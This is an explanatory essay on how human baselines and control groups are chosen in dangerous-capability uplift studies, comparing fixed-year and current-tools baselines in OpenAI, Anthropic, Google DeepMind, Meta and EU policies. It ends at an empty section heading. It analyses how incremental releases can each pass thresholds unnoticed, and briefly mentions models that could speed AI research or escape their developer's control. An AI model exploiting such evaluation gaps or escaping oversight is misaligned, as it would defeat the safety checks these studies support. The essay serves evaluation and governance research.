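# Human expert baselines in dangerous capability evaluations when experts themselves use AI

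## What uplift studies and expert baselines measure

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Developers run these tests on their new models and publish the results in a report called a system card. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) write that the results are relied on by developers' own safety policies, the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) also cite state laws in New York and California that require public reporting of safety evaluations.

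A capability threshold connects a test to a decision. It is a level of model ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards or stop. The developer writes the threshold in fairly general terms, picks tests that stand in for it, and decides what result on each test would count as a warning. McCaslin and colleagues want every report to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. This is difficult because a raw score doesn't by itself show how dangerous a model is. Someone has to compare the score with a reference point, usually what people can do.

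Some evaluations test the model alone. For its GPT-6.2 models of November 2026, OpenAI collected 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public and had the model estimate, from a description of each experiment, how likely it was to support a given hypothesis. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes this test and another in which the model carried out part of a simulated laboratory workflow. Scores on such tests mean little without an expert baseline, the recorded performance of trained specialists on the same task, which sets a level for the model to reach. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report who the human participants were, how the developer recruited them, how well they did and how their test differed from the model's, because model reports have sometimes described a model as "above human average" without defining which humans.

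An uplift study tests people by randomly assigning them to two groups, one with access to the model under test and a control group without it. Both groups work on the same tasks under the same time limit, and graders score the answers, ideally without knowing which group produced them. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill and motivation, so if their scores differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is the effect of having the model.

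Uplift is the size of that gap. If a share *p₁* of the people with the model succeed and a share *p₀* of the control group succeed, uplift can be written as the difference, *p₁ − p₀*, or the ratio, *p₁ / p₀*. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both 4 percentage points, but the first is fivefold and the second only 1.08-fold. If a thousand people made the attempt, either rise would mean forty more successes, so the difference is the better guide to added harm. The ratio shows how many times more likely a person is to succeed with the model, but it is undefined when nobody in the control group succeeds, which can easily happen on a hard task.

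The word "uplift" suggests improvement, but access to AI does not always improve performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the neutral term "treatment effect" for that reason, and because organisations disagree about what "uplift" means. The UK AI Safety Institute has tied it to misuse by bad actors, while OpenAI has used it for gains from one model version to the next. Here, "uplift" means the effect of AI access on people's performance, whether positive or negative.

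### An early study, and why its control group had only the internet

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published in January 2024, shows the method in its original form. It tested GPT-4, a large language model (LLM) that is now several generations old. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. A random half of each group worked with the internet alone. The other half also had GPT-4, and the experts among them used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

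In OpenAI's study of GPT-4, experts and students completed five written tasks, one for each stage in creating a biological threat. Specialists at the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and graded the answers blind. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although OpenAI noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison. With about 25 people in each of the four groups, the study could detect only very large effects. It also measured only access to information, since participants did no laboratory work.

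OpenAI intended the study as a "tripwire" that would signal the need for caution and further testing. It chose a score of 8 out of 10 as the level of increased concern and counted how many people in each group reached it. On almost every task, more people did so with GPT-4 than without, but the differences were again not statistically significant. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not tell whether they mattered, because it did not know how large an increase would be dangerous. It also pointed out that the usual statistical tests guard against false alarms, whereas in this field missing a real increase may do far more harm.

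Earlier tests had shown that GPT-4 could produce information relevant to biological threats, but so could a search engine, and a model that only repeats what anyone can look up adds no danger. OpenAI therefore chose its control group to measure improvement over existing resources, which it took to mean the internet.

Even then the two were not quite the same, because ChatGPT was itself a website. The study therefore disqualified any control participant who used generative AI, including the AI features that search engines had begun to offer. This rule makes sense if the question is what language models add to a world without them. That was a natural question in early 2024, at least about experts, since very few of them used a language model daily, though around half of the students already did.

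### Control group and baseline

In the OpenAI study, "the internet without AI" was both what the control group could use and the standard for judging whether GPT-4 was dangerous. Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed 16 people with experience running uplift studies, distinguish between a control group, which is used to identify the model's effect within one study, and a baseline, which is the reference point for judging results across studies or over time. The baseline need not be any study's control group.

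Confusing uplift studies with expert baselines was harmless while "existing tools" meant the same thing from year to year. McCaslin and colleagues quote one definition of an uplift study as measuring a model's effect relative to "status quo tools (e.g. internet search)". Those tools, including internet search, have since changed.

An uplift study does not need a control group without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave every participant AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model, and METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The people with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after roughly 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This measures the newer model's advantage over the older one,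 but it can't show how much Fable 5 helps compared with having no AI, because everyone in the study had AI.

### One trial, two answers

An invented example shows how much can depend on the baseline. Suppose researchers randomly assign 600 people to three groups of 200 and give them all the same task. The first group may use only the tools of 2021, before capable chatbots. The second may also use any publicly available AI model. The third may use all of that plus a new, unreleased model. The task is completed by 10 people (5%) in the first group, 40 (20%) in the second and 50 (25%) in the third.

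The new model's uplift is 20 points, or fivefold, when measured against the tools of 2021, but 5 points, or 1.25-fold, when measured against the models already public. Both results are correct and come from the same trial data. The models already public account for the other 15 points, a fourfold increase over the 2021 tools.

Suppose the developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that at least doubles people's success rate. The new model far exceeds that threshold in the 2021 comparison and falls far short of it in the other, and the promise does not specify which comparison counts. Real thresholds often have this gap. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* observes that many of them refer to increasing human capabilities or automating expert work without specifying whether the humans in the comparison have AI. It proposes a template for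 reporting results that includes the words "compared with", followed by a blank for the alternative. Filling in the blank would not resolve the disagreement over which comparison counts, but it would make that disagreement visible.

The baseline also affects how much a trial can establish. With 200 people in each group, the 20-point uplift has a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 27 points, so there is little doubt that it is real. The interval for the 5-point uplift runs from about −3 to 13, so the new model may not have helped at all. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point gain at these success rates, a trial would need about 1,100 people per group, compared with roughly 50 for the 20-point gain. Studies of that size are rare. Among the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the median had 110 participants in total and only three had more than 1,000.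 Comparisons with current tools will therefore tend to find "no significant uplift" partly because the studies are small, and that finding is not evidence of safety.

### Three ways that everyday AI use changes the comparison

People often say that widespread AI use has "contaminated" uplift studies. The word covers only one of the problems.

Contamination proper happens within the trial, when participants who were meant to work without AI use it anyway, either deliberately or through a feature of an ordinary tool. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues contrasted this with a drug trial, where a patient in the control group probably cannot get the drug. Chatbots are available to anyone with a browser. If the chatbot helps, the control group does better than it would have without AI, and the measured uplift shrinks. In the invented example, the 5% would rise towards 20%, though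 the group would still be labelled "2021 tools".

Changes in people's skills and habits can also alter the result, even when everyone follows the rules. Another interviewee expected little uplift from someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Uplift would then be larger with the same model and task. Changes in the control group might also increase measured uplift. A scientist who has spent two years asking a model first may have become slower at working through the literature unaided, and part of the "uplift" would then come from taking away a familiar tool. OpenAI's 2024 study found that earlier experience with language models had no effect on accuracy, though its subgroups were too small to settle the matter.

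The last change affects even a well-run trial. A control group could follow every rule and still have the skills people had in 2021, and the 5% would accurately measure an option that no attacker is limited to any more. An attacker refused by one developer can use another company's model, or an open one that runs on their own computer. Paskov and colleagues treat this as a problem with baselines rather than controls, because the comparison that matters for a decision changes as openly available models improve and AI spreads through everyday tools. Locked-down computers can reduce contamination, and researchers can measure or train participants' skill with AI, but no similar fix exists for a change in the attacker's alternatives, because it changes the question the trial needs to answer.

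AI use is now very common among the people these studies recruit as experts. A 2025 survey that Aiken (2026) cites found that 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools in their work, up from 37% a year earlier. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026), a survey of more than 600 scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, found that nearly half used some form of AI every day and that the average reported saving was nearly seven hours a week. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 46.6% of those surveyed used AI intensively in their research, 30.6% frequently, 15.5% sometimes and 7.2% rarely or never.

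These figures are probably somewhat high. The scientists came from online panels, which Hall notes may over-represent frequent users, and "AI" here includes specialised scientific models as well as chatbots. But the figures would have to be enormously overstated for current conditions to resemble those of early 2024. In a random sample of 50 scientists from a population like the one surveyed, the same number as OpenAI's experts, about four would rarely or never use AI. The rest would have to give up part of how they normally work if they were assigned to a control group without AI.

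The same survey suggests that the loss would vary by task. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Planning and analysis on a computer have changed more than work at the bench, so a ban on AI is probably more artificial in a written exercise like OpenAI's than in a laboratory study.

A capability threshold can be set or interpreted in three ways. The first uses a fixed-year baseline, the tools available in a stated past year such as 2021 or 2023, so that the measurement still includes the whole effect of AI however ordinary AI becomes. The second uses a current-tools baseline, everything people can use today, including released AI models, so that the result reflects marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. The third uses an absolute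 threshold, defined by a completed task or an outcome reached, with no comparison to human performance.

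## The case for a baseline fixed at a past year

In the invented trial, models that were already public had raised the success rate from 5% to 20%. Suppose that rise came from a series of releases, each of which multiplied the success rate by 1.25. Six releases would raise it from 5% to 6.3%, 7.8%, 9.8%, 12.2%, 15.3% and then about 19%. Suppose also that every developer has promised stronger safeguards for a model that doubles the success rate, and that each compares its model with what is already public. None of the six releases would trigger the promise. The fourth would trigger it if developers compared their models with the starting year instead, because 12.2% is more than double 5%.

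The best argument for a fixed-year baseline is that risk still matters when it arrives in small steps. Critics of moving baselines call the failure to notice such gradual risk the boiling frog problem. Developers make it worse by releasing models, because a company's last model joins the "existing tools" against which it judges the next one. A company that released models more often, in smaller steps, would therefore find each one safer than if it had saved the same progress for one big release.

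A fixed year also makes for better records. Suppose a model tested in 2024 added 10 points and a model tested in 2026 added 5, each measured against the tools of its own year. The newer model may be weaker, or the tools may have improved, and the two numbers aren't enough to tell which. Measuring both models against the tools of one fixed year would make the results comparable, and a government could track the growth in the total help from AI across models and companies.

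### The wording in the policies

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's public commitments on catastrophic risk, has a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly assist people who have only a basic science background. To judge this, Anthropic compares what attackers could do with unrestricted use of the model to what they could do with "2023-level online resources". It assumes the attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the policy "aims to measure risk relative to the world in 2023" so that the company can understand how much risk current models are creating, and concedes that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

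OpenAI set an earlier baseline in its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025. Under the framework, a model that reaches "High" capability needs strong safeguards before release. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches that level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI defines this assistance as "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021".

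OpenAI also uses a past year in deciding which dangers to track. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Net new means that nobody could currently bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost or with that kind of attacker, using "existing tools and resources (e.g., available as of 2021)" and no frontier AI. This is sensible because harm that people could already do without AI is a poor reason to hold back a model. But the definition mixes what is possible now, what was possible in 2021 and what is possible without frontier AI, which are no longer the same. For example, a laboratory method published in 2024 exists now and needs no frontier AI, but it was not available in 2021. The "e.g." suggests that OpenAI meant 2021 only as an example here, whereas the year is fixed in the biology threshold.

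OpenAI's 2021 baseline almost entirely excludes language models, while Anthropic's 2023 baseline includes early ones. The public had no capable chatbot in 2021, but by the end of 2023 anyone could pay for GPT-4. It is unclear whether "online resources" include chatbots, though Anthropic's later wording suggests that they do. In its April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured biological uplift "relative to what could be achieved using tools available in 2023" and added that AI models were much less capable then.

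### What happened to the years in later versions

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the 2023 comparison unchanged, but the company removed it when it rewrote the whole document as version 3.0, in force from February 2026. The threshold for known weapons in version 3.0 is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and it no longer specifies a baseline. The Mythos Preview system card, published six weeks later, still used 2023. The 2023 baseline was then part of a description of method rather than a written commitment, which made it easier to change quietly.

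Leaving it out caused a problem almost at once. Version 3.0 also has a threshold for novel weapons, again worded as significant help, but to groups that may include experts. Anthropic admitted in the system card that on a very literal reading Mythos Preview and "many other models" already met this threshold, because they make people more productive in general. The company had meant much greater help, comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert.

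Anthropic revised that threshold in May 2026, according to its public log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes the year again, but only in a footnote. The threshold now depends on whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do what would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The footnote's example of "otherwise" is a world with "access only to the best AI models as of 2023". The threshold for known weapons still has no year.

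OpenAI has been more consistent in its choice of baseline. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document on how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, repeats the 2021 wording exactly for the middle tier of chemical and biological risk. But for the lowest tier, OpenAI compares the model with publicly available information or search engines and gives no year, so the same table contains both a fixed baseline and a moving one.

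### California's exclusion

One of the laws behind that framework is California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which concerns catastrophic risks. In OpenAI's framework, these include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The act appears to exclude information from a model if the public can get much the same information from a source other than a foundation model, which is a large general-purpose model like those behind chatbots.

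If the exclusion works that way, it sets a baseline without AI, but only for information. A developer could discount information found in libraries and on ordinary websites but, as supporters of a fixed year want, could not discount an answer merely because a rival's chatbot also gives it. However, this baseline would change as the web changes, and it is unclear how it would treat text that a chatbot wrote and someone then posted on an ordinary website.

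The larger gap is that uplift is about what people can do, not only what information they can find. No website works out why a particular person's experiment failed, even when the underlying facts are public. An exclusion in a definition also doesn't require anyone to run a trial or form a control group. SB 53 therefore doesn't set a no-AI baseline for uplift, though a developer arguing that its model reveals nothing new would have to prove it using sources other than AI models.

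### Dating human performance and the pace of progress

A past year can also serve as the baseline for how well people work or how fast a field advances. Developers need this most for AI research, because the experts used for comparison are their own staff, who get each new model first.

OpenAI counts a model as High in self-improvement if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". Without the fixed year, the baseline would rise as researchers adopted better AI. A researcher who already had a comparable AI assistant would gain only the difference between that assistant and the new model, so a company could automate most of its research without any single model reaching the threshold.

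At its higher level, "Critical", OpenAI would halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. One way to reach this level is to produce a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keep that up for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which puts the 2024 pace at about 20 weeks per generation.

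Anthropic chose a longer stretch of history. Its October 2024 policy used effective training compute, a measure that combines the computing power spent on training with improvements in algorithms. The threshold was a one-year increase equal to two years at the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that rate at 35-fold a year, from a 4.2-fold yearly growth in computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements made after training:

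4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35, and 35² ≈ 1,000 (rounded down from about 1,200).

The factor of 3 was an informal estimate. If it were 2, the yearly rate would be about 24-fold and the threshold about 550-fold, less than half the threshold that a factor of 3 gives. Fixing the years keeps the reference period constant, but someone still has to measure what happened in it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the dates in a simpler form, describing a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April 2026, version 3.1 replaced the dates with a comparison to the rate of progress Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". It also added the condition that automation must plausibly have been a substantial cause of the doubling. Anthropic explained that readers could have taken the old wording to mean doubling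 researchers' productivity, when it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve.

In July Anthropic added a second comparison. Progress must now also be double the fastest rate it has observed, over at least three model generations, without significant AI contributions. Suppose progress used to run at 1 unit a year, would have slowed to 0.4 without AI because the easy ideas are gone, and runs at 1 with AI. Progress is then 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than it was in the past. Anthropic decided that such a case should not count, since a slowdown from other causes might continue to cancel the speedup from AI.

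A baseline fixed at a past year is reasonable for a threshold meant to catch the start of a runaway process. It is also observable, because the pace of past generations is on record, whereas today's pace without AI would have to be guessed. But AI could be doing most of the work of advancing the field without crossing the threshold, so the threshold is a poor measure of how dependent research has become on AI.

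### Working out who made the gains

When people and AI do research together, comparing progress with the pace of a past year doesn't show whether the people or the AI caused any speedup. Anthropic had to answer that question for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic combined results from hundreds of benchmarks, covering about 300 models, into a single capability score. For its own best models over time, it fitted one straight line to the scores of the earlier releases and another to those of the later ones. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on which of three break points it used. If progress had not accelerated, Anthropic could have ruled out acceleration by AI without further work, but because it had, the company needed to find the cause.

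Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the people involved. The company concluded from these interviews that the advances it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the models then available. It acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least substantiate publicly, because the details were sensitive, and it shared more of them with external reviewers.

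Interviews with researchers are too weak to rely on so heavily for judging how much AI contributed to an advance. Researchers may misremember or underrate a tool that has become routine, and they have some stake in the credit. Even when they are completely honest, the contributions can be hard to separate. If a researcher had the idea and a model wrote the code for the two hundred experiments that separated it from worse ideas, the advance needed both. Settling the question would require knowing how much longer the work would have taken without AI, and nobody repeated the year's work without AI to find out.

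Anthropic also pointed out that the steeper line reflects work done with earlier models, so even an acceleration caused by AI would not show what Mythos Preview itself could do. This measurement will therefore always be at least one model behind. In addition, when staff followed up several early reports that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution, the contributions turned out to be smaller than reported, though Anthropic noted that it had followed up only the positive claims.

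In a survey, technical staff estimated how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with having no AI at all, and the geometric mean was about fourfold. Anthropic argued that this falls well short of doubling overall progress, because research also needs computing power, and estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or about 40-fold. On the simplest assumption, that progress grows as researcher output raised to a fixed power *e*, 40^*e* = 2, which gives *e* ≈ 0.19. The fourfold uplift would then speed up progress by 4^0.19, or about 1.3-fold.

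The conclusion depends heavily on that exponent. If *e* were 0.5, a fourfold uplift would be enough for a doubling. The fourfold figure is also shaky, since staff were comparing their present work with a way of working they had given up. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but said it held this view with less confidence than for any previous model. The lower confidence seems right, because the case that AI was not responsible rests on judgements by the company's own staff, and those will get harder as fewer people remember what the work was like before.

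### Using a baseline that nobody can recreate

Uplift studies face the same difficulty, because nobody can now recruit people who use only the tools available in 2021. A researcher can take AI away from participants for a day, but cannot restore the habits they had before they used it.

One way around this is to use data recorded at the time. Anthropic did something close to this with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies. Since 2018, Dyno had given a short exercise to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. They had to predict how well RNA sequences function from a small set of measurements, then design better ones. They were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it, and Mythos Preview had a two-hour limit on tool use. Dyno graded the people and the model against the same rubric. Because the sequences were unpublished,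 the model could not have learned them in training. On average, it scored in the top quarter of the human range.

Old scores are valuable because they stay fixed as people's habits change. But a record that runs from 2018 into the chatbot era is a fixed-year baseline only if someone separates the early participants from the later ones, and with 57 people in all, the early group could be small. The record is also an expert baseline, so it can't measure uplift.

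To measure uplift from old data, researchers would have to compare people using a new model today with a past control group, such as the roughly 50 participants who had only the internet in OpenAI's 2024 study. The comparison would lack random assignment, so any difference in recruitment, motivation or grading between the two years would look like uplift. The old tasks would also still have to be hard enough, and they may not be. Anthropic omitted from the Mythos Preview card every biological and chemical test on which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, had already reached the ceiling.

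The choice of year can also be challenged. Anthropic says it wants to see how much risk current models create, which is a reason to use a year before those models but not to choose 2023 in particular. OpenAI gives no reason for 2021. For biology, the choice between 2021 and 2023 may matter little. OpenAI's small 2024 study found no significant gain from GPT-4, so giving the control group GPT-4 might barely change its results. The two-year difference could matter much more for programming and AI research, where chatbots became useful sooner.

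A stronger objection is that fixing the year does not define how much help counts. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's biology threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. This is a serious flaw when hardly anyone could have succeeded in 2021, because almost any later success looks like a huge multiple of the baseline.

### When every new model is over the line

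The practical objection is that a fixed baseline eventually stops distinguishing between models. OpenAI first applied its 2025 framework to o3 and o4-mini, and judged both below High in every category. It later recalled that its models were approaching High in biology by June 2025. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI treated all three models in the family, including Luna, the cheapest, as High in biology and chemistry.

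If models improve while the baseline stays fixed, more of them should cross the threshold. Once one model has crossed it, its successors will too, unless the developer deliberately builds a weaker model. As a precaution, OpenAI has also sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence of this but could not rule it out. A fixed-year threshold can therefore eventually apply to nearly every release, including some for which nobody has measured any uplift.

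Supporters of a fixed year can accept all this and still argue that later models with the same capability should count as crossing the threshold. Developers add safeguards because of what a model can help someone do, and the tenth model that can help a novice make a weapon is no less helpful than the first. OpenAI points out that many safeguards can be reused from one release to the next, so the burden of staying above the threshold should fall. OpenAI and Anthropic also have higher thresholds, such as those for novel weapons, to tell newer models apart. Anthropic now promises to acknowledge significant risk in absolute terms, even where its own models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

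This answer is convincing for deciding whether a model needs safeguards. Developers turn safeguards on once, when a model crosses the threshold, so the threshold doesn't have to distinguish between later models. The answer is much less help in deciding whether to hold a particular model back. The benefit of withholding a model depends on whether an attacker can already get equivalent help from an unprotected model elsewhere, and a comparison with 2021 doesn't take that into account.

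## The case for comparing with tools attackers already have

A developer's decision about releasing a model can affect only what happens afterward. In the invented trial, 20% of people succeeded with the models already public, and 25% succeeded when they also had the new one. If a thousand attackers tried, withholding the new model would prevent about 50 successes. Attackers would still have the public models, which account for another 150 successes above the 2021 rate. A comparison with 2021 includes all 200, four times as many as the decision can affect.

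Supporters of a current-tools baseline conclude that a release decision should depend on how much the model would help an attacker who already uses public models. The burden of delays and strict safeguards falls mostly on biologists, security staff and other legitimate users, which is hard to justify if the model gives attackers nothing new. The argument assumes that attackers can get equivalent help elsewhere and that the developer's choice has no effect on what other developers do.

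### The original argument

The argument comes from a debate about open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone can run and modify the model. An early policy brief, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), called for judging open models against closed models or older technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase society's risk from deliberate misuse beyond the risk from closed models or existing technology such as web search.

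Kapoor and colleagues' method for assessing the risk from open models has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add to that risk, estimates how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They stressed that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't establish by itself that open models increase risk.

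Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier for non-experts to produce. The judgement about vulnerabilities was about the models of early 2024. Models have improved so much since then that it is weak evidence about current ones, so anyone who relies on marginal risk has to keep measuring it.

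Kapoor and colleagues also claimed less for the method than some of its later users have. They allowed comparisons with current conditions and with hypothetical alternatives, such as offering the same model only through a service its developer controls. They said the method was not a complete guide to release decisions, because it doesn't weigh benefits against added risk and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

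The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) describes a broad consensus that the risks of open release should be judged in marginal terms, so that restrictions stay proportionate. In the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) agree that marginal risk is generally a sensible measure. It is also easier to estimate than total risk, since catastrophes are rare. However, they object to using a competitor's model as the baseline. European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, but it requires new systems to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. An aviation company would struggle to persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

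### What company policies permit

Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors, some only by implication. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI considers other developers' releases only after it has classified a model. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model that counts as High in biology when compared with the tools of 2021 remains High whatever anyone else releases. But section 4.3 lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards if another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that such a release has occurred and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also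 announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

The same framework contains a looser version of the comparison. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", which it estimates from other companies' models and public evidence of their safeguards. The framework doesn't apply section 4.3's conditions to this step, so OpenAI could apparently count a competitor's weak safeguards in an ordinary release decision without specifically announcing it. OpenAI says in its later *Frontier Governance Framework* that the *Preparedness Framework* remains in use.

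The blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* welcomes the public acknowledgement but finds "more protective" too weak a standard, because two companies could each claim that the other was the reckless one. It proposes that OpenAI name the other company, and that a trusted third party check that OpenAI's model is no more capable than the other company's and that its protections include all of the other company's and more. The capability check matters most, because a competitor's unprotected model is a poor reason to release a much stronger one with weak safeguards.

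Meta's threshold for classifying a model as critical includes a comparison with other tools. Williams and colleagues report that, under the February 2025 version of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, a model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario that would not occur without "this particular model". Meta can therefore release a model that gives dangerous help without classifying it as critical, provided that something else gives the same help. It is unclear how Meta applies this test. Williams and colleagues describe the February text, but Meta updated the framework to version 1.1 in July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025).

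Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) allows the company to consider other public models' capabilities and safeguards when it decides whether the remaining risk from a model that has reached a misuse threshold is acceptable. The framework gives the example that if similarly capable models have few mitigations, releasing its own model probably adds little risk. Google DeepMind can therefore release a model with weaker mitigations than it would otherwise need, and the clause doesn't require it to disclose this or to remain safer than competing models. The company may also accept less protection against theft than it recommends, if its security at least matches that of comparable models.

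Google DeepMind's list of considerations for release doesn't include other public models when the model being released could speed up AI research or escape human control. That seems right, because an unprotected chatbot elsewhere gives an attacker an alternative but doesn't make a model that evades its own developer any less dangerous.

Such a clause can widen, as Anthropic's did. Williams and colleagues report that the 2023 version of its policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could consider lowering its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic argued that the added risk would then be small, and said it would press for regulation in the United States. The May 2025 version kept the clause.

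### The European Union's comparisons

A developer that signs the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) can skip some of the required work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model is one whose risks are acceptable, whereas OpenAI's section 4.3 concerns a competitor's model that lacks adequate safeguards.

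The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* limits which models can serve as the reference. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 or have passed a full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards, so it will usually have to choose one of its own models. The new model must not create a materially different risk scenario, score higher on relevant benchmarks by more than a negligible margin of error, or have known differences that would materially increase the risk.

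A developer whose model passes does not have to give independent evaluators free access to it after release or publish a summary of its safety report. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the developer is also exempt from having independent evaluators test the model. It must still justify the comparison to the AI Office. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

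These exemptions cover testing and publication, but they don't let a developer weaken its safeguards because a competitor's are weak. Williams and colleagues consider it unclear whether EU rules allow that on other grounds. For security, however, the European Commission's Code uses a current-tools baseline. The commitment to protect a model from theft doesn't apply if the model is less capable than at least one whose weights anyone can download. The argument is most convincing here, because a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than a free one.

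### Ten small steps

The main objection is what one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called the boiling frog problem. Paskov and colleagues also warn that outdated baselines mislead in the other direction, because they describe conditions that no longer exist.

Take again the series of releases that each multiply an attacker's 5% chance of success by 1.25 and then join the baseline for the next. After ten releases,

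5% × 1.25¹⁰ ≈ 47%.

Every developer in the series measures the same 1.25-fold uplift, but each release adds more successes than the last. The first adds 1.25 percentage points to the success rate and the tenth adds 9.3. A developer watching for a gain of 5 points would not see one until the eighth release, which raises the rate from about 24% to 30%.

Ordinary trials would probably miss the early steps. A trial would need about 5,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 5% to 6.25%. Even the tenth step would need about 440 per group, which is eight times the size of the median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed. Ten developers could each run an honest trial and report no significant uplift while the attacker's chance of success rose ninefold.

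Responsibility is also hard to assign. If five companies made two releases each, no company would have multiplied the success rate by more than about 1.56. Each could truthfully say that attackers already had nearly as much help from someone else's model. The first company releases a model with weak safeguards because it adds little risk, and the second cites that model as an existing tool when it releases a slightly better one. Under these policies, each company's release influences what the others do, although the marginal risk argument takes their behaviour as given. Williams and colleagues point out that safeguards could also erode suddenly if a single defector led many companies to lower theirs at the same time.

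Releasing a model can add risk even if attackers already have access to an equally capable one. Some harms grow with the number of users, and an attacker who would never set up an open model might use a popular assistant. Two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either is alone.

Companies may also misjudge their competitors' models. Williams and colleagues note that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections while it was still determining whether the model had crossed its threshold. Another company's model is harder to judge, because its developer may exaggerate what it can do and keep some of its safeguards secret. Both would make lowering one's own safeguards look safer than it is.

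### What the replies can fix

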